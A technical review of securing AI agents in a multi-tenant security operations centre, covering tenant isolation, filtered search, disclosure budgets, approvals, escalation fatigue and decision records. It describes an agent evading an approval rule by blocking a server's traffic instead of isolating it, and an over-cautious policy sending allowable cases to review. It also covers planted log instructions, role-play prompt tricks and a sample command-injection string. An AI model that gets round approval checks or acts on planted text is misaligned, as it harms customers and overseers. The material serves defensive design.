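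1. Customer A's contract allows the provider to share indicators from A's incidents.
2. An analyst has confirmed that the address is hostile.
3. The address does not belong to A or to one of A's partners, and it does not contain A's name.
4. A program copies the address into a fixed form that has room only for the address, the type of attack and the month.
5. A named person approves the release, and the system records it.

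The fixed form keeps out anything the agent wrote. A free-text note could name the victim or pass an instruction planted in A's logs to B's agent. The form gives only the month of the attack because an exact time could let B match it to a service outage that A had announced.

Removing A's name may not hide A's identity. The provider has only two customers, so B can work out that any indicator from another customer's incident came from A. With n customers and no other clues, B's chance of naming the victim correctly is 1/(n − 1), which is 1 with two customers and 1/40 with 41. The provider could ask A to agree to a release that B will be able to trace, or it could wait until a public threat feed lists the address and use that data instead of A's.

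The agent should not be able to trigger a release itself, since text in a log could then cause it to do so. A mistaken release is also permanent. The provider can remove the firewall rule at B, but B's staff may already have read it.

The same rule has to cover what the search finds. If the provider searches customer B's logs and finds the address there too, that fact belongs to B, so telling A that "another customer has seen this" requires a release from B.

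Once the address is on the provider's list, the agent can propose the block at B again, this time with a permitted source. The proposal still has to pass B's own approval rules.

### Taking the customer from the credential

All of these checks work only if the verifier can identify which customer a session belongs to. In Arceo and Narsing's design, that information comes from the login system, which issues a credential identifying the user. The server turns this into attributes such as a team or a project, compares them with the attributes attached to the data, and denies access unless a rule permits it. It does this when a request arrives, when it selects a data store, and when the store reads its records.

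The system identifies the tenant without using the model's output. If the search tool had a "customer" field for the agent to fill in, a log entry that read "this server has moved to customer B" might redirect the search. An agent with one account for all customers could also become a confused deputy, so the alert on A's finance server should open a session whose credential works only for A. The log store would then refuse a request for B's logs even if the verifier had wrongly allowed it.

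The tenant filter also has to be out of the agent's reach. Suppose the agent writes a search for a server name or an address, and the gateway adds the customer to the end:

`host = 'fin-01' OR address = '203.0.113.7' AND customer = 'A'`

In SQL, a common query language, AND applies before OR, so the filter applies only to the address condition. The search therefore returns entries about every server called fin-01, including any that B owns. Brackets around the agent's part would fix this query, but an agent can write queries in many forms. It is safer for the log store to select A's records first and run the agent's query only on those. Many databases offer this as row-level security.

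### Filtering before the search

Agents often search by similarity, for example to find past incidents that resemble the current one. The system represents each document as a list of numbers and returns the documents closest to the query. Arceo and Narsing point out that this ranks documents by relevance and ignores who may read them. A secure search should return only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ ∧ P(u, d) = permit}

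These are the documents d in the collection D that are relevant enough to the query q and that the policy P permits the user u to read. The formula does not specify which test comes first, but the order greatly affects the results.

Suppose customer A owns 1 per cent of the documents in a shared store. The system finds the ten closest documents and then removes those that belong to other customers. If the ranking takes no account of ownership, the average number left is

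10 × 0.01 = 0.1

The chance that nothing is left is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The system would have to fetch about 1,000 documents to keep ten on average. In practice the loss may be smaller when the query names A's server, because the search will then favour A's documents, but not when the query describes the incident only in general terms. No data has leaked, but the agent may conclude from an empty result that A has had no similar incident. Filtering first gives the agent the ten closest documents among A's own.

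Arceo and Narsing measured this loss on a database that can filter only after the search. They fetched five times as many results as they needed, to allow for those the filter would remove. The search found all the documents that belonged in its top five results when the store held 100 pieces of text, but 10 per cent of them with 1,000 pieces, 1 per cent with 10,000 and 0.2 per cent with 50,000. They recommend databases that filter during the search.

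Their main test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In each configuration, they made 300 attempts to retrieve another tenant's documents, such as a finance user asking for engineering material. At least one forbidden passage came back in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts without the filter and in none with it. They also tried 90 prompts that used tricks such as posing as someone in another role, which retrieved forbidden data in 62 or 80 per cent of cases without the filter, depending on the configuration, and in none with it. The filter doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so these tricks can't get round it. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, compared with three to seven seconds for a reply from the hosted model.

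The filter also prevented every leak when it ran in the client, the program that the user controls. But a compromised client can skip the filter and call the store directly. When Arceo and Narsing moved the whole loop of model and tool calls to the server, each request took about three seconds longer. In a SOC, the agent is on the client side, so the filter should run in the log store or the gateway.

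The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a filter that removes other tenants' documents will return none of them if it has the correct owner for each document and the correct identity of the requester. The researchers supplied both correctly by using a mock login service and labelling the documents themselves. A SOC could get either wrong. If an engineer connects one of B's firewalls under A's name, the filter will give B's logs to A. Arceo and Narsing also exclude malicious insiders, a compromised server, and leaks through timing or shared caches. The filter also does not affect anything the model memorised in training.

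### Separate caches, memory and machines

Data can also leak after a properly filtered search if the system keeps the results where another tenant's session can reach them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues threats to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and includes systems that share a context window between users' sessions. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the same protocol, describes a similar risk in the key-value cache, where a model server keeps partly processed prompts for reuse. For document search, the survey suggests giving each tenant a separate index or filtering by tenant.

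Ordinary caches can also mix up customers' data. If the provider's system stores a summary of customer A's server under the name "fin-01", a later question about customer B's server of the same name could return the summary of A's server. The cache should therefore store and look up each entry by both customer and server name. The agent's long-term memory needs the same separation.

Separate machines for each customer remove many of these risks, and some SOCs already use them. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, engineers worried about leakage between customer environments. The head of security at one managed provider said that each customer had its own server and its own instance, so the language-model tools were separated in the same way. An engineer at a managed provider wanted a design that made it impossible to mix customers' data. These accounts describe how the systems should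 work, and the researchers did not test whether the separation held.

Giving each tenant its own copy of every model is expensive because, as Arceo and Narsing calculate, a company with N tenants and M models would need N × M deployments instead of M. For a small managed provider, a reasonable compromise is to separate each customer's logs and agent memory and share only the model server, with its cache divided by customer.

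Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, tested a design with much more separation. Each tenant has its own model instance, its own document database and its own password, and the system deletes all session data after use. Their tests looked for leaks that remained:

| Test | Failures |
|---|---|
| Guessing or stealing the password to a tenant's database | 2 of 35 attempts |
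| Exposure of sensitive data through shared system logs | 2 of 20 log entries |
| Deleting local files when the program crashes | 3 of 30 runs |
| Deleting server data when the network or the server fails | 4 of 30 runs |
| Starting deletion on time when the device is busy or saving power | 2 of 10 runs |
| Preventing capture of the screen | 50 per cent, assumed |

Zhang and colleagues combine the first two results into a success rate of 92 per cent and the other four into 76.75 per cent. The second figure is hard to interpret because it includes an estimated screen-capture rate. In the three deletion tests they ran, 61 of 70 runs succeeded, or 87 per cent. Those runs included crashes and network failures, so they don't give an everyday failure rate, but the nine failed runs contradict the claim that the design achieves "complete session ephemerality".

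The individual failures are more useful to a SOC than the averages. The shared logs leaked data even though the databases and models were separate, so system logs also need tenant labels and filters. The program sent its deletion request only once, and the data stayed on the server because the connection was lost. A SOC should repeat the request and treat the data as still present until the server confirms the deletion.

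The 55 separation tests did not include hostile prompts, although Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that no hostile prompts succeeded. They leave document-search pipelines and formal checks of cache clearing to future work. A SOC can't delete everything, because it needs the evidence from an incident and a record of its decisions. It can delete the model's working context and keep the evidence and decision record in the customer's own store.

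### Sending data to an outside model

With a hosted model, data also goes to the company that runs it. All but one of the 25 practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study distrusted model vendors, and almost all thought a SOC could easily reduce the risk of data leakage by running models on its own machines. Yet 19 of the 25 said they used commercial cloud models in their SOC. The interviewers had presented data leakage as one of five risks to assess, so it is unclear how many would have raised it unprompted. One head of security described employees forwarding data to their private email so they could paste it into ChatGPT, which a gateway in front of the agent would not stop.

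Zhang and colleagues suggest encrypting documents with a key that expires, so that any copies the vendor keeps become unreadable. This can't protect text that a hosted model processes, because the vendor has to receive that text in readable form. The provider must therefore remove sensitive details before sending anything.

The simplest way to keep sensitive details from the model is to replace them with placeholders. The model reads "HOST_1 connected to ADDRESS_1" and proposes isolating HOST_1, and a local program puts the real name back before the verifier checks the action. But a program that searches for known patterns will miss some secrets. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that pattern-based redaction missed 16.5 per cent of sensitive items overall and 88 per cent in programming tasks, where passwords and connection details were inside the code.

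PlanTwin sends no raw text to the hosted model. A local program describes each object in a fixed form, with broad categories instead of exact values. A log file might become "artifact 17: log stream, authentication records, restricted, recent". The hosted model plans with these descriptions, and local software carries out the steps on the real files. In 60 invented tasks, none of the sensitive items reached the model, as expected from the design.

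The loss of detail made the plans worse. Yu and colleagues scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its operations matched the expected ones. On the security incident tasks, three of the four hosted models scored 0.06 to 0.07 lower with PlanTwin than with the full data. The fourth model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.48. A SOC would also need something local to examine the logs, because a model that sees only "authentication records" can request a comparison but can't detect a strange login.

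### Disclosure budgets

Even broad details can identify an object when enough of them are disclosed, so a check that looks at each detail separately might approve them all and still let the object be identified. Yu and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees PlanTwin's description of a file and has to pick the file out of 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time. Knowing the type of file raised this to 33.5 per cent, and adding its role, such as "payment service", raised it to 78.6 per cent. With all the disclosed fields, the attacker was right 94.1 per cent of the time.

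PlanTwin therefore keeps a running total for each object. If Δ_t(o) is the cost of the new information about object o disclosed at turn t, the total after T turns is

B(o) = Δ₁(o) + … + Δ_T(o)

The system permits another disclosure about an object only if the object's new total would stay within its threshold, τ(o). Disclosing the object's type adds 0.5 to the total, and disclosing its role adds 2. Each tag that describes its contents adds 1, and each link to another object adds 3, because relationships are highly identifying. Repeating a field that the model has already received adds nothing.

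This example uses the finance server's login records and an invented threshold of 6. Disclosing the records' type and role brings the total to 2.5, and disclosing two content tags raises it to 4.5. Disclosing a link to customer A's payroll database would raise it to 7.5, so the system withholds the link.

The costs are estimates, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that the budget mathematically guarantees privacy. Their experiment suggests that the default costs are too low for a threshold like this one. Type and role together cost only 2.5, but they let the simulated attacker identify the file in 78.6 per cent of trials. The experiment applied no budget, so it shows why a limit is needed but not how well this one works. A SOC could repeat the experiment on its own records and use the results to set the thresholds.

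A strict budget can also run out before the work is done. When Yu and colleagues ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the totals, the tasks used up the budgets and the system withheld eight objects completely. Average plan quality barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.767, but quality on the programming tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because they kept returning to the same objects. An investigation also keeps returning to the same server, so that server's budget could run out during an attack. The provider would then need a local model or an analyst to continue the investigation. Resetting the budget for each new session would avoid the interruption, but the vendor may be able to link the sessions and add up the disclosures.

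PlanTwin keeps a total for each object and uses the highest total as its measure of overall exposure. That measure could stay low even if the vendor received a few details about each of customer A's 200 machines, and those details together might identify A. The provider would therefore also need a total for each customer.

The same accounting works for the release rule. B may be unable to tell where any single indicator came from, but after a year it may have a list of attacks on payroll software, port-management systems and ships' radios. If one of the provider's other customers is a shipping company, B can probably guess that the indicators came from that company. The provider can count the indicators it has released from each customer's incidents and have a person review the whole list before releasing more.

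## Approvals, escalation and the decision record

The provider's agent may have good evidence that customer A's finance server is compromised and still not have permission to isolate it. Isolation stops A's finance staff from working, so the provider's policy requires A's approval. A note in the case file that reads "approved, go ahead" is not enough for a verifier, because it doesn't specify the action, the machine or when the approval expires.

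### What an approval has to state

The change tickets in Addington's registry offer a model, because each one permits only certain actions during a set period. A ticket for restarting the finance server tonight would therefore not permit isolating it this afternoon, even if the same person could approve both. An approval for the isolation could contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What the verifier compares it with |
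|---|---|---|
| Approver | Customer A's security manager, as identified by the login system | The list of approvers in A's contract |
| Action | Isolate host | The proposed tool call |
| Target | Customer A, asset 4417 | The proposed tool call and the inventory |
| Ticket | The incident ticket for this alert | The ticket's status and scope |
| Valid | 14:10 to 14:40 | The time of execution |
| Uses | One | The number of earlier attempts |

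The approver also has to know what the action will do. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, designed a set of controls for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. A gateway suspends every call that needs approval and shows a human approver the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the changes. A's manager would learn very little from "Isolate asset 4417" alone, so the preview could list the services that the isolation would stop.

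### Binding an approval to one action

In Podala Narasimha's design, each approval covers a single call. The gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any part of the input changes:

h = H(tool, arguments)

When the agent makes the call, the gateway computes the hash again and compares it with the earlier one. Suppose A's manager approves isolating asset 4417, and the agent then reads more logs and changes the target to A's domain controller. The hashes differ, so the gateway requests a new approval.

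The hash covers only the data that goes into it. If both customers have a server called fin-01 and the call contains only that name, an approval for A's server has the same hash as one for B's. Network addresses have a similar weakness, because an address may move to another machine between approval and execution. The arguments should therefore include the customer and a permanent asset number. The gateway also has to put the arguments into a standard form before hashing them, so that a harmless change in field order doesn't void a valid approval.

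An approved action can become more harmful even if its arguments stay the same. Customer A's manager approved isolating the finance server at 14:10, but by evening the customer may have started its payroll run there, and isolating the server would then do far more harm. Approvals must therefore expire. A short approval period reduces this risk but does not remove it, since the payroll run could start at 14:20. The version numbers in Zhu and Wang's permits would also detect that change, provided the system tracks the payroll schedule.

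The number of uses, the last field in the table, is harder to enforce than it looks. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has the system use up each permit before the tool runs, so a failed run still counts as a use. This suits a restoration, which may have partly run before it reported an error. But if the EDR times out during an isolation, someone might have to call A's manager again in the middle of an attack.

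Single-use permits can also fail to stop repetition. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes agents that lose a tool's confirmation, ask again and receive a fresh permit for the same action, so the action runs twice even though each permit is used only once. The remedy is to count uses against the action rather than the permit, up to a number the approver confirmed. The provider could allow three attempts at the isolation and one at the restoration.

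### Autonomy tiers

An organisation that required approval for everything would gain little from an agent. Podala Narasimha sets the requirement by the type of tool and the environment in which it acts:

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change or a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a human reviews the draft |
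| Act: change a system | Automatic | Notify a human | Approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Staging is a copy of the live system used for testing. A SOC works almost entirely in production, so it would need different columns, such as test machines, employees' laptops, production servers and Tier-0 systems. The provider's agent might isolate a laptop and notify its owner, wait for approval before isolating the finance server, and never isolate a domain controller. For restoring a server, requiring approval and preserved evidence seems better than denying the action outright. Restoration overwrites the server's disk, so it arguably belongs in the bottom row, but denying it every time would leave the SOC unable to use the agent for recovery.

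The paper's sample policy does not match the paper's table. The table makes restarting an application in development automatic, but the policy has no rule for it, so the default denies it. The policy requires approval for a restart in production, but it records this in two separate fields, one marking the action as allowed and the other marking it as subject to approval. A gateway that read only the first field would run the restart without waiting for approval, a mistake that a single verdict of *escalate* avoids.

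Coding agents already handle approvals in several ways. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code's default mode asks for approval before every action, while Devin asks once for the plan and again for the finished code. Cursor lets an administrator choose to allow an action, warn the user, require a further check or deny it. A SOC could approve the plan once, as Devin's users do, and have the gateway issue a separate permit for each action whose target the plan already fixes. Later decisions, such as which backup to restore from, would still need their own approval.

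### Removing, holding or returning an unapproved action

If an action lacks approval, the verifier can remove it from the plan, hold it for a human, or return it to the agent with a reason. SOCpilot's main setting removes it. Barbieri and colleagues also recalculated their results as if the verifier had held the 466 removed actions. Task coverage, the share of the analysts' recorded actions that also appear in the plan, did not suffer. Precision fell compared with removal, as did the overlap between the plan P and the analysts' actions H:

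J(P, H) = |P ∩ H| / |P ∪ H|

Precision is the share of the plan's actions that the analysts also recorded. Suppose the analysts collected evidence, isolated the host and reset the credentials, while the plan contains the first two actions and an unapproved restoration. Removing the restoration instead of holding it raises precision from 2/3 to 1 and overlap from 1/2 to 2/3, while coverage stays at 2/3.

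The comparison could hardly have favoured holding. The 466 removed actions were 431 restorations and 35 isolations, exactly the number of each that the models proposed and the analysts had not recorded. The procedure that translated the analysts' tasks into catalogue actions never produced a restoration, so even a sensible restoration would have lowered the score. The drop in precision therefore measures how much extra material analysts would have to read, and does not show that the extra proposals were bad.

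Barbieri and colleagues preferred removal because it gave the clearest record of repairs and left the least doubt about the workflow. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but removal can hide an urgent request in a SOC, as in the conflict between R1 and R4.

Returning a blocked action to the agent helps only if the agent gets a usable reason. Agent-Lock's loop returns only "Blocked by policy". One of Podala Narasimha's messages names a permitted alternative: "agents may not delete workloads; open a GitOps PR instead", meaning a draft change that a colleague reviews. But an agent looking for an alternative may find one that avoids approval. If isolation needs approval and blocking an address does not, the agent can cut off the finance server by blocking all its traffic at the firewall. The approval rule should therefore cover every action that has the same effect as isolation. Podala Narasimha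 also includes a circuit breaker, which hands the incident to a human after repeated denials, repeated failed repairs of the same object, or a change that does not improve the original alert.

Holding is therefore the default. The agent can collect evidence while A's manager considers the isolation, but the restoration has to wait because it depends on the isolation. If the manager does not answer within a few minutes, the system should send the request to the next approver on the contract's list, and it should never treat silence as consent.

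### Whether a proposal can break an approval rule

A natural objection to counting these 466 actions as violations is that SOCpilot's copilot only recommends actions to an analyst, which is how one asks for approval. On this view, a plan that includes a restoration breaks no rule until someone carries it out without approval.

Barbieri and colleagues count the proposal as non-compliant because the institution's approval logs are private, and outsiders could not check the result if the verifier assumed that unseen approvals existed. They accept that some of the actions may have been acceptable in a context that the published data do not show.

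That is a sound reason not to assume that an approval existed, but it does not answer the objection that none was needed yet at the proposal stage. The plan's wording matters. A busy analyst who reads "Restore the host" in a list of steps may think that someone has approved it, but "Ask customer A to approve restoring the host" could not be misread that way. SOCpilot's plans are bare lists of action names, so they cannot show this difference. A fairer count would treat a restoration as a fault in the plan if it is not marked as needing approval and as a request if it is, and would reserve "violation" for execution without approval. The objection does not apply to an agent that executes its own proposals, because its next step is to carry out the action.

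### Escalation as a limited resource

Every held action takes some of a person's attention. Addington treats that attention as scarce and states a rule for spending it:

min E[I | v] over v ∈ {ALLOW, ESCALATE}, subject to v = ALLOW ⇒ (a, S) ∈ L_safe

Here I is the burden of interrupting someone, *a* is the action, S is the current state of the organisation's records, and L_safe is the set of action and state combinations that satisfy the safety rules. The system chooses the verdict with the lower expected burden, but may allow an action only if its combination with S is in L_safe. Allowing an action interrupts nobody, so the rule in effect allows everything in L_safe and escalates the rest. Addington intends the allowed actions to be low-risk ones that stay within budget, rest on trusted evidence and fall in an approved period.

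The difficult decision is therefore where to set L_safe, and the formula does not help with that. It also does not account for how many requests the analyst has already handled that day. Addington lists the burden of escalation among the things to measure but reports no figure for it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect of a growing load. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C and then gets worse with each further review. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

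r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, a reviewer's reliability falls to 60 per cent at the 45th review and reaches its floor of 20 per cent at the 65th. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents. Escalating all of them let 57 per cent of the dangerous actions through, because the reviewer tired. Escalating 64 per cent, the best rate, let 42 per cent of the dangerous actions through.

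An attacker can exploit the same decline. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let a malicious action through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26 per cent reached that rate after about 100. This attack would take little effort in a SOC, where anyone can send scans that raise alerts and lead the agent to propose responses.

Turan calls these modelling results. The curve follows from an assumed decline from which the reviewer never recovers, even overnight, and two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by design. The simulation gives a SOC a reason to look for its analysts' limit but does not estimate it. The simulated guard could only allow an action or escalate it, whereas a SOC with a full queue can also leave low-priority actions undone, or group 40 isolations with the same cause into one request that lists every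 target.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

Researchers have documented overload from alerts much better than overload from approvals. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites interview studies that link large volumes of uneven alerts to impaired decisions, and notes that few experiments have tested what leads analysts to escalate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports more than a year of fieldwork in a SOC. Over its last four months, analysts reused an AI companion's output in more than 90 per cent of the closing reports for which they had consulted it. That may reflect good output, uncritical acceptance or both.

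The most direct evidence comes from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving users' files. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Incident reports cannot show how often such approvals cause no harm, and SOC analysts have professional duties that a programmer at home does not.

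The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. A SOC that relies on human approvals should therefore measure whether they work, for example by tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy states.

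A rejection rate may fall because the agent has improved or because reviewers are checking less carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a way to distinguish the two by sending reviewers some proposals with a material error and blocking those actions before they take effect. If reviewers miss the planted errors late in a shift, the SOC can shorten the shift or move people between tasks, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

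### The decision record

Months later, customer A may ask why its finance server was offline for an afternoon. The provider can answer only if it kept a record when it made the decision:

| Part of the record | Entry for the isolation |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent's original text, the exact call, and any repair |
| Facts used | The inventory entry, the calendar and the evidence, with their values and the time of reading |
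| Rules | Each rule that applied, and the policy version |
| Verdict | Escalate, with the reason |
| Approver | A's security manager, what the screen showed her, and her answer |
| Result | The EDR's confirmation, or its error |

The result needs its own row because an approved isolation may never have happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates recommendation, decision and execution for this reason, and calls the chain connecting them *decision–action lineage*. When one agent delegates to another, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the whole chain of delegation to the record. An entry that names only the last agent cannot show whose authority it acted under.

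The record must contain copies of the facts behind each decision, because the inventory will have changed by the time anyone reviews the decision. *Faramesh* (2026) counts a record as complete only if an outsider without access to the agent can use it to repeat the decision on identical inputs and confirm that nobody has altered the record. Agent-Lock logs the policy version with each verdict. Addington argues that the question after an accident then becomes whether the policy was correct, rather than why the AI failed. But a correct policy can still produce a wrong verdict if the inventory listed a finance server in the wrong tier, and only a copy of the inventory entry would show that error. Addington's loop also writes no entry when a proposal fails the schema check, although a run of malformed proposals could be an early sign that someone has manipulated the agent.

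*Brain API* (2026) compares a full decision record with an ordinary log of requests and verdicts. The full record contained the answers to all six of an auditor's questions, while the log contained the answers to two. The test used only ten decisions, and two of the questions were about rejected alternatives, which an ordinary log never receives. In all ten cases, the record was enough to confirm that the system had picked the highest-ranked option marked as passing the policy. That check assumes the marks are correct, so it would not reveal a rule that the system had applied wrongly.

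Records also limit what the provider can claim. Under the definition in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditor can test a claim only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, but an auditor can test "Every isolation at customer A in March had an approval under policy version 12" if the gateway's log covers every isolation that month. If part of the log is missing, the claim is undecidable, and the audit should name the missing part.

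### Evidence checks and replay in VeriWeave

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, combine approvals, evidence and records in one verifier for business agents. Each rule *q* lists the types of evidence it requires, T_q. An action *x* with submitted evidence E meets the requirement if

G_q(x) = ∀η ∈ T_q, ∃e ∈ E: type(e) = η ∧ A(e) = 1

Each required evidence type η needs at least one item *e* that the system accepts, written A(e) = 1. Ten chat messages supporting an isolation therefore cannot replace a missing change ticket. The system scores each item on factors such as its source's authority, its age, its signature and whether other evidence contradicts it, and accepts items that score above a threshold.

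VeriWeave can send a request to a human even when the agent's evidence is complete. In one example, an agent wants to install new software in production and submits an approved change ticket, test results and a rollback plan. VeriWeave still sends the request to a human, because the documents show that the preparations are complete but not that a responsible person has accepted this installation now. It also sends a human any action that no rule covers, which is less restrictive than blocking the action but takes more of the reviewer's time.

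A test of VeriWeave used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed on every one, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave wrongly allowed none, but it sent 30 of the 80 cases it should have allowed to review, and these made up 60 per cent of its 50-case review queue. Two other rule engines with equivalent policies also sent 30 such cases to review, so the likely cause is an over-cautious policy rather than VeriWeave's code. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that so many unnecessary reviews can lead teams to bypass the gate or approve requests mechanically.

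VeriWeave links its records into a chain. If R_i is the latest record and h_{i−1} the hash of the chain before it, the new hash is

h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ‖ R_i)

Altering an old record changes its hash and every later one, so checking the chain reveals the edit. But someone who controls the whole store can hide an edit by recomputing those hashes. The provider should therefore keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that the store's administrators cannot change, perhaps with customer A. Deleting personal data from a record could also break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by hashing a fingerprint of the content instead of the encrypted content, so an operator can erase the content and still verify the chain.

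Complete records allow two kinds of rerun. The first, historical replay, applies the policy version in force at the time and should return the original verdict. If it does not, the record is incomplete or the verifier has changed. The second applies a new policy to past records to test it, as Addington recommends. From the results, the SOC can also draw up a *decision diff*, a list of the actions that the new policy would newly allow, review or deny. For example, before letting its agent isolate laptops without approval, the provider could see how many of last month's escalations would disappear, and whether any of those laptops belonged to somebody whose work A cannot interrupt.

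A decision diff compares only verdicts. If the new policy allows an isolation that A's manager refused in March, the record cannot show what the isolation would have done. The agent would also have proposed different next steps, so the later entries in that incident no longer apply. A new rule may also depend on a fact that nobody recorded at the time, such as whether the laptop's owner was travelling. The replay should then return "undecidable" for that action, because using today's value could produce a verdict that the verifier would not have reached in March.

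## Schema validity and the order of the checks

The rules on sources, customers and approvals use particular fields of a proposal, and they produce sensible results only if those fields are present and in the expected form. A schema check confirms that they are. It is usually the quickest check a verifier runs, and it is easy to overrate because a proposal that passes looks precise and official.

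### What a schema check establishes

Addington illustrates Agent-Lock's schema with a proposal to isolate a machine that seems to be contacting an attacker's control server. The table compares what a schema check could confirm about each field with what it would leave open:

| Field | Value in the example | A schema check can confirm | It cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | `ISOLATE_HOST` | The name is in the action catalogue | The rules permit this isolation |
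| Target | `192.168.1.55` | The text has the form of a network address | Which machine has that address |
| Risk level | `HIGH` | The value is on a fixed list | The risk really is high |
| Preconditions | One entry, with source, log reference and a confidence of 0.95 | Each entry has these parts, and the confidence is a number from 0 to 1 | The log entry exists and supports the action |
| Rollback plan | `unisolate_host_id_55` | The field contains text | The plan would undo this isolation |

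A correctly formatted target may still not identify a single machine. Addresses that begin with 192.168 are private, so any organisation can use them inside its own network, and customers A and B could both have a machine at 192.168.1.55. The rollback plan uses "host id 55" instead, and the format of the two fields doesn't show whether they refer to the same machine. The schema should therefore require the customer and permanent asset number, which approvals also need.

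Structure does make those later rules easier to apply. The source check described earlier can look up a log entry because Agent-Lock gives the reference its own field. It could not reliably find the entry from a sentence such as "the EDR confirmed the traffic". The justification is still free text, so a schema can do little more than limit its length.

A schema can also relate one field to another. PlanTwin, by Yu and colleagues, gives each type of object its own list of permitted operations. The provider's catalogue could likewise accept "restore" when the target is a server and reject it when the target is a user account.

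The program that reads the proposal can also introduce errors. Agent-Lock's proposals are in JSON, a common text format for structured data. If the field "target" appears twice, one program may use the first value and another the last, so the verifier could check a laptop while the EDR isolates the finance server. The verifier should reject duplicate and unknown fields. The enforcement point should then pass on the values that the verifier read instead of the agent's original text.

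### A valid query for the wrong logs

Log searches show most clearly the difference between a valid action and a permitted one. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, Saju and Azim (2026) had language models write queries for two SIEMs, IBM QRadar and Google SecOps. They compiled allow-lists of each product's reserved words, functions, field names and clause order. They report that 88 per cent of the generated queries ran without changes. They call the lists hard constraints but supply them in the model's prompt, and the only processing they describe after generation removes formatting and isolates the query. Parsing each finished query and checking it against the lists would be stricter.

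Even a perfect parser would accept this invented query in QRadar's language:

`SELECT username, sourceip FROM events WHERE destinationip = '203.0.113.7' LAST 7 DAYS`

The query's words and their order are correct. But if the provider's agent ran it with an account that covers both customers, the results could include the names of customer B's staff in an investigation for customer A. A measure of how many queries run successfully would count this one.

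Rules can also check a search more precisely if the schema has separate fields for the time range, the columns and the search terms. A rule can then limit searches to seven days or withhold the username column, whereas with a single text field called "query" the rules can only test a string. The customer's identity should still come from the session's credential, as the discussion of data isolation recommended.

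### A closed vocabulary for remedies

Koutidis and colleagues restrict the language model further for actions that change machines. Besides the screening proxy described earlier, their system has a central manager that writes the commands from the model's proposals. The model only chooses an *intent* from a closed list and supplies the arguments. The six intents are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, and run a custom script built from the manager's template.

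The manager holds a command template for each operating system. "Block address" becomes a firewall command on Linux and a different one on Windows, with the model's address inserted in the right place. Three checks come before any command leaves the manager:

1. The intent must be in the closed list.
2. Every argument must match the pattern for its type, such as the strict form of an internet address.
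3. The finished command must use a program on a short approved list and contain no shell metacharacters or destructive patterns.

Shell metacharacters are symbols with a special meaning on the command line, such as the semicolon, which separates one command from the next. Suppose an attacker gets the model to supply `203.0.113.7; reboot` as the address. The second check rejects it because the text is not an address, and the third would catch the semicolon if the second missed it. The third check matters more for file names, because a legitimate file name can contain almost anything, so the pattern for it has to be loose.

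Koutidis and colleagues say that this leaves only the choice of intent and argument open to attack. That is a large reduction, because the model can't invent a new command. But the address of customer A's payroll service passes all three checks, and so does the deletion of a file that the investigators need as evidence. A process number can also pass and still cause harm later, because operating systems reuse these numbers and another program may have it by the time the command runs.

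### Why detailed rules need typed arguments

A rule can give the wrong result when a value has the wrong type. Suppose the provider limits an isolation to 120 minutes and the agent sends the duration as the text "90". A program that compares the two values as text sorts "90" after "120", because 9 comes after 1, so it blocks a permitted isolation. The same program would allow an isolation of "1000" minutes, more than 16 hours, because "1000" sorts before "120".

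Rules that forbid an action are especially exposed to values of the wrong type. In a sample policy by Podala Narasimha, one rule forbids an agent to shut down an application by scaling it to zero running copies. The rule checks whether the requested number equals 0. In Rego, the policy's language, the text "0" and the number 0 are different values, so a request with the text would not match the rule. For a production system, the policy would then send the request to a human for approval instead of denying it. If the human approved it and the tool then converted the text to a number, the application would stop.

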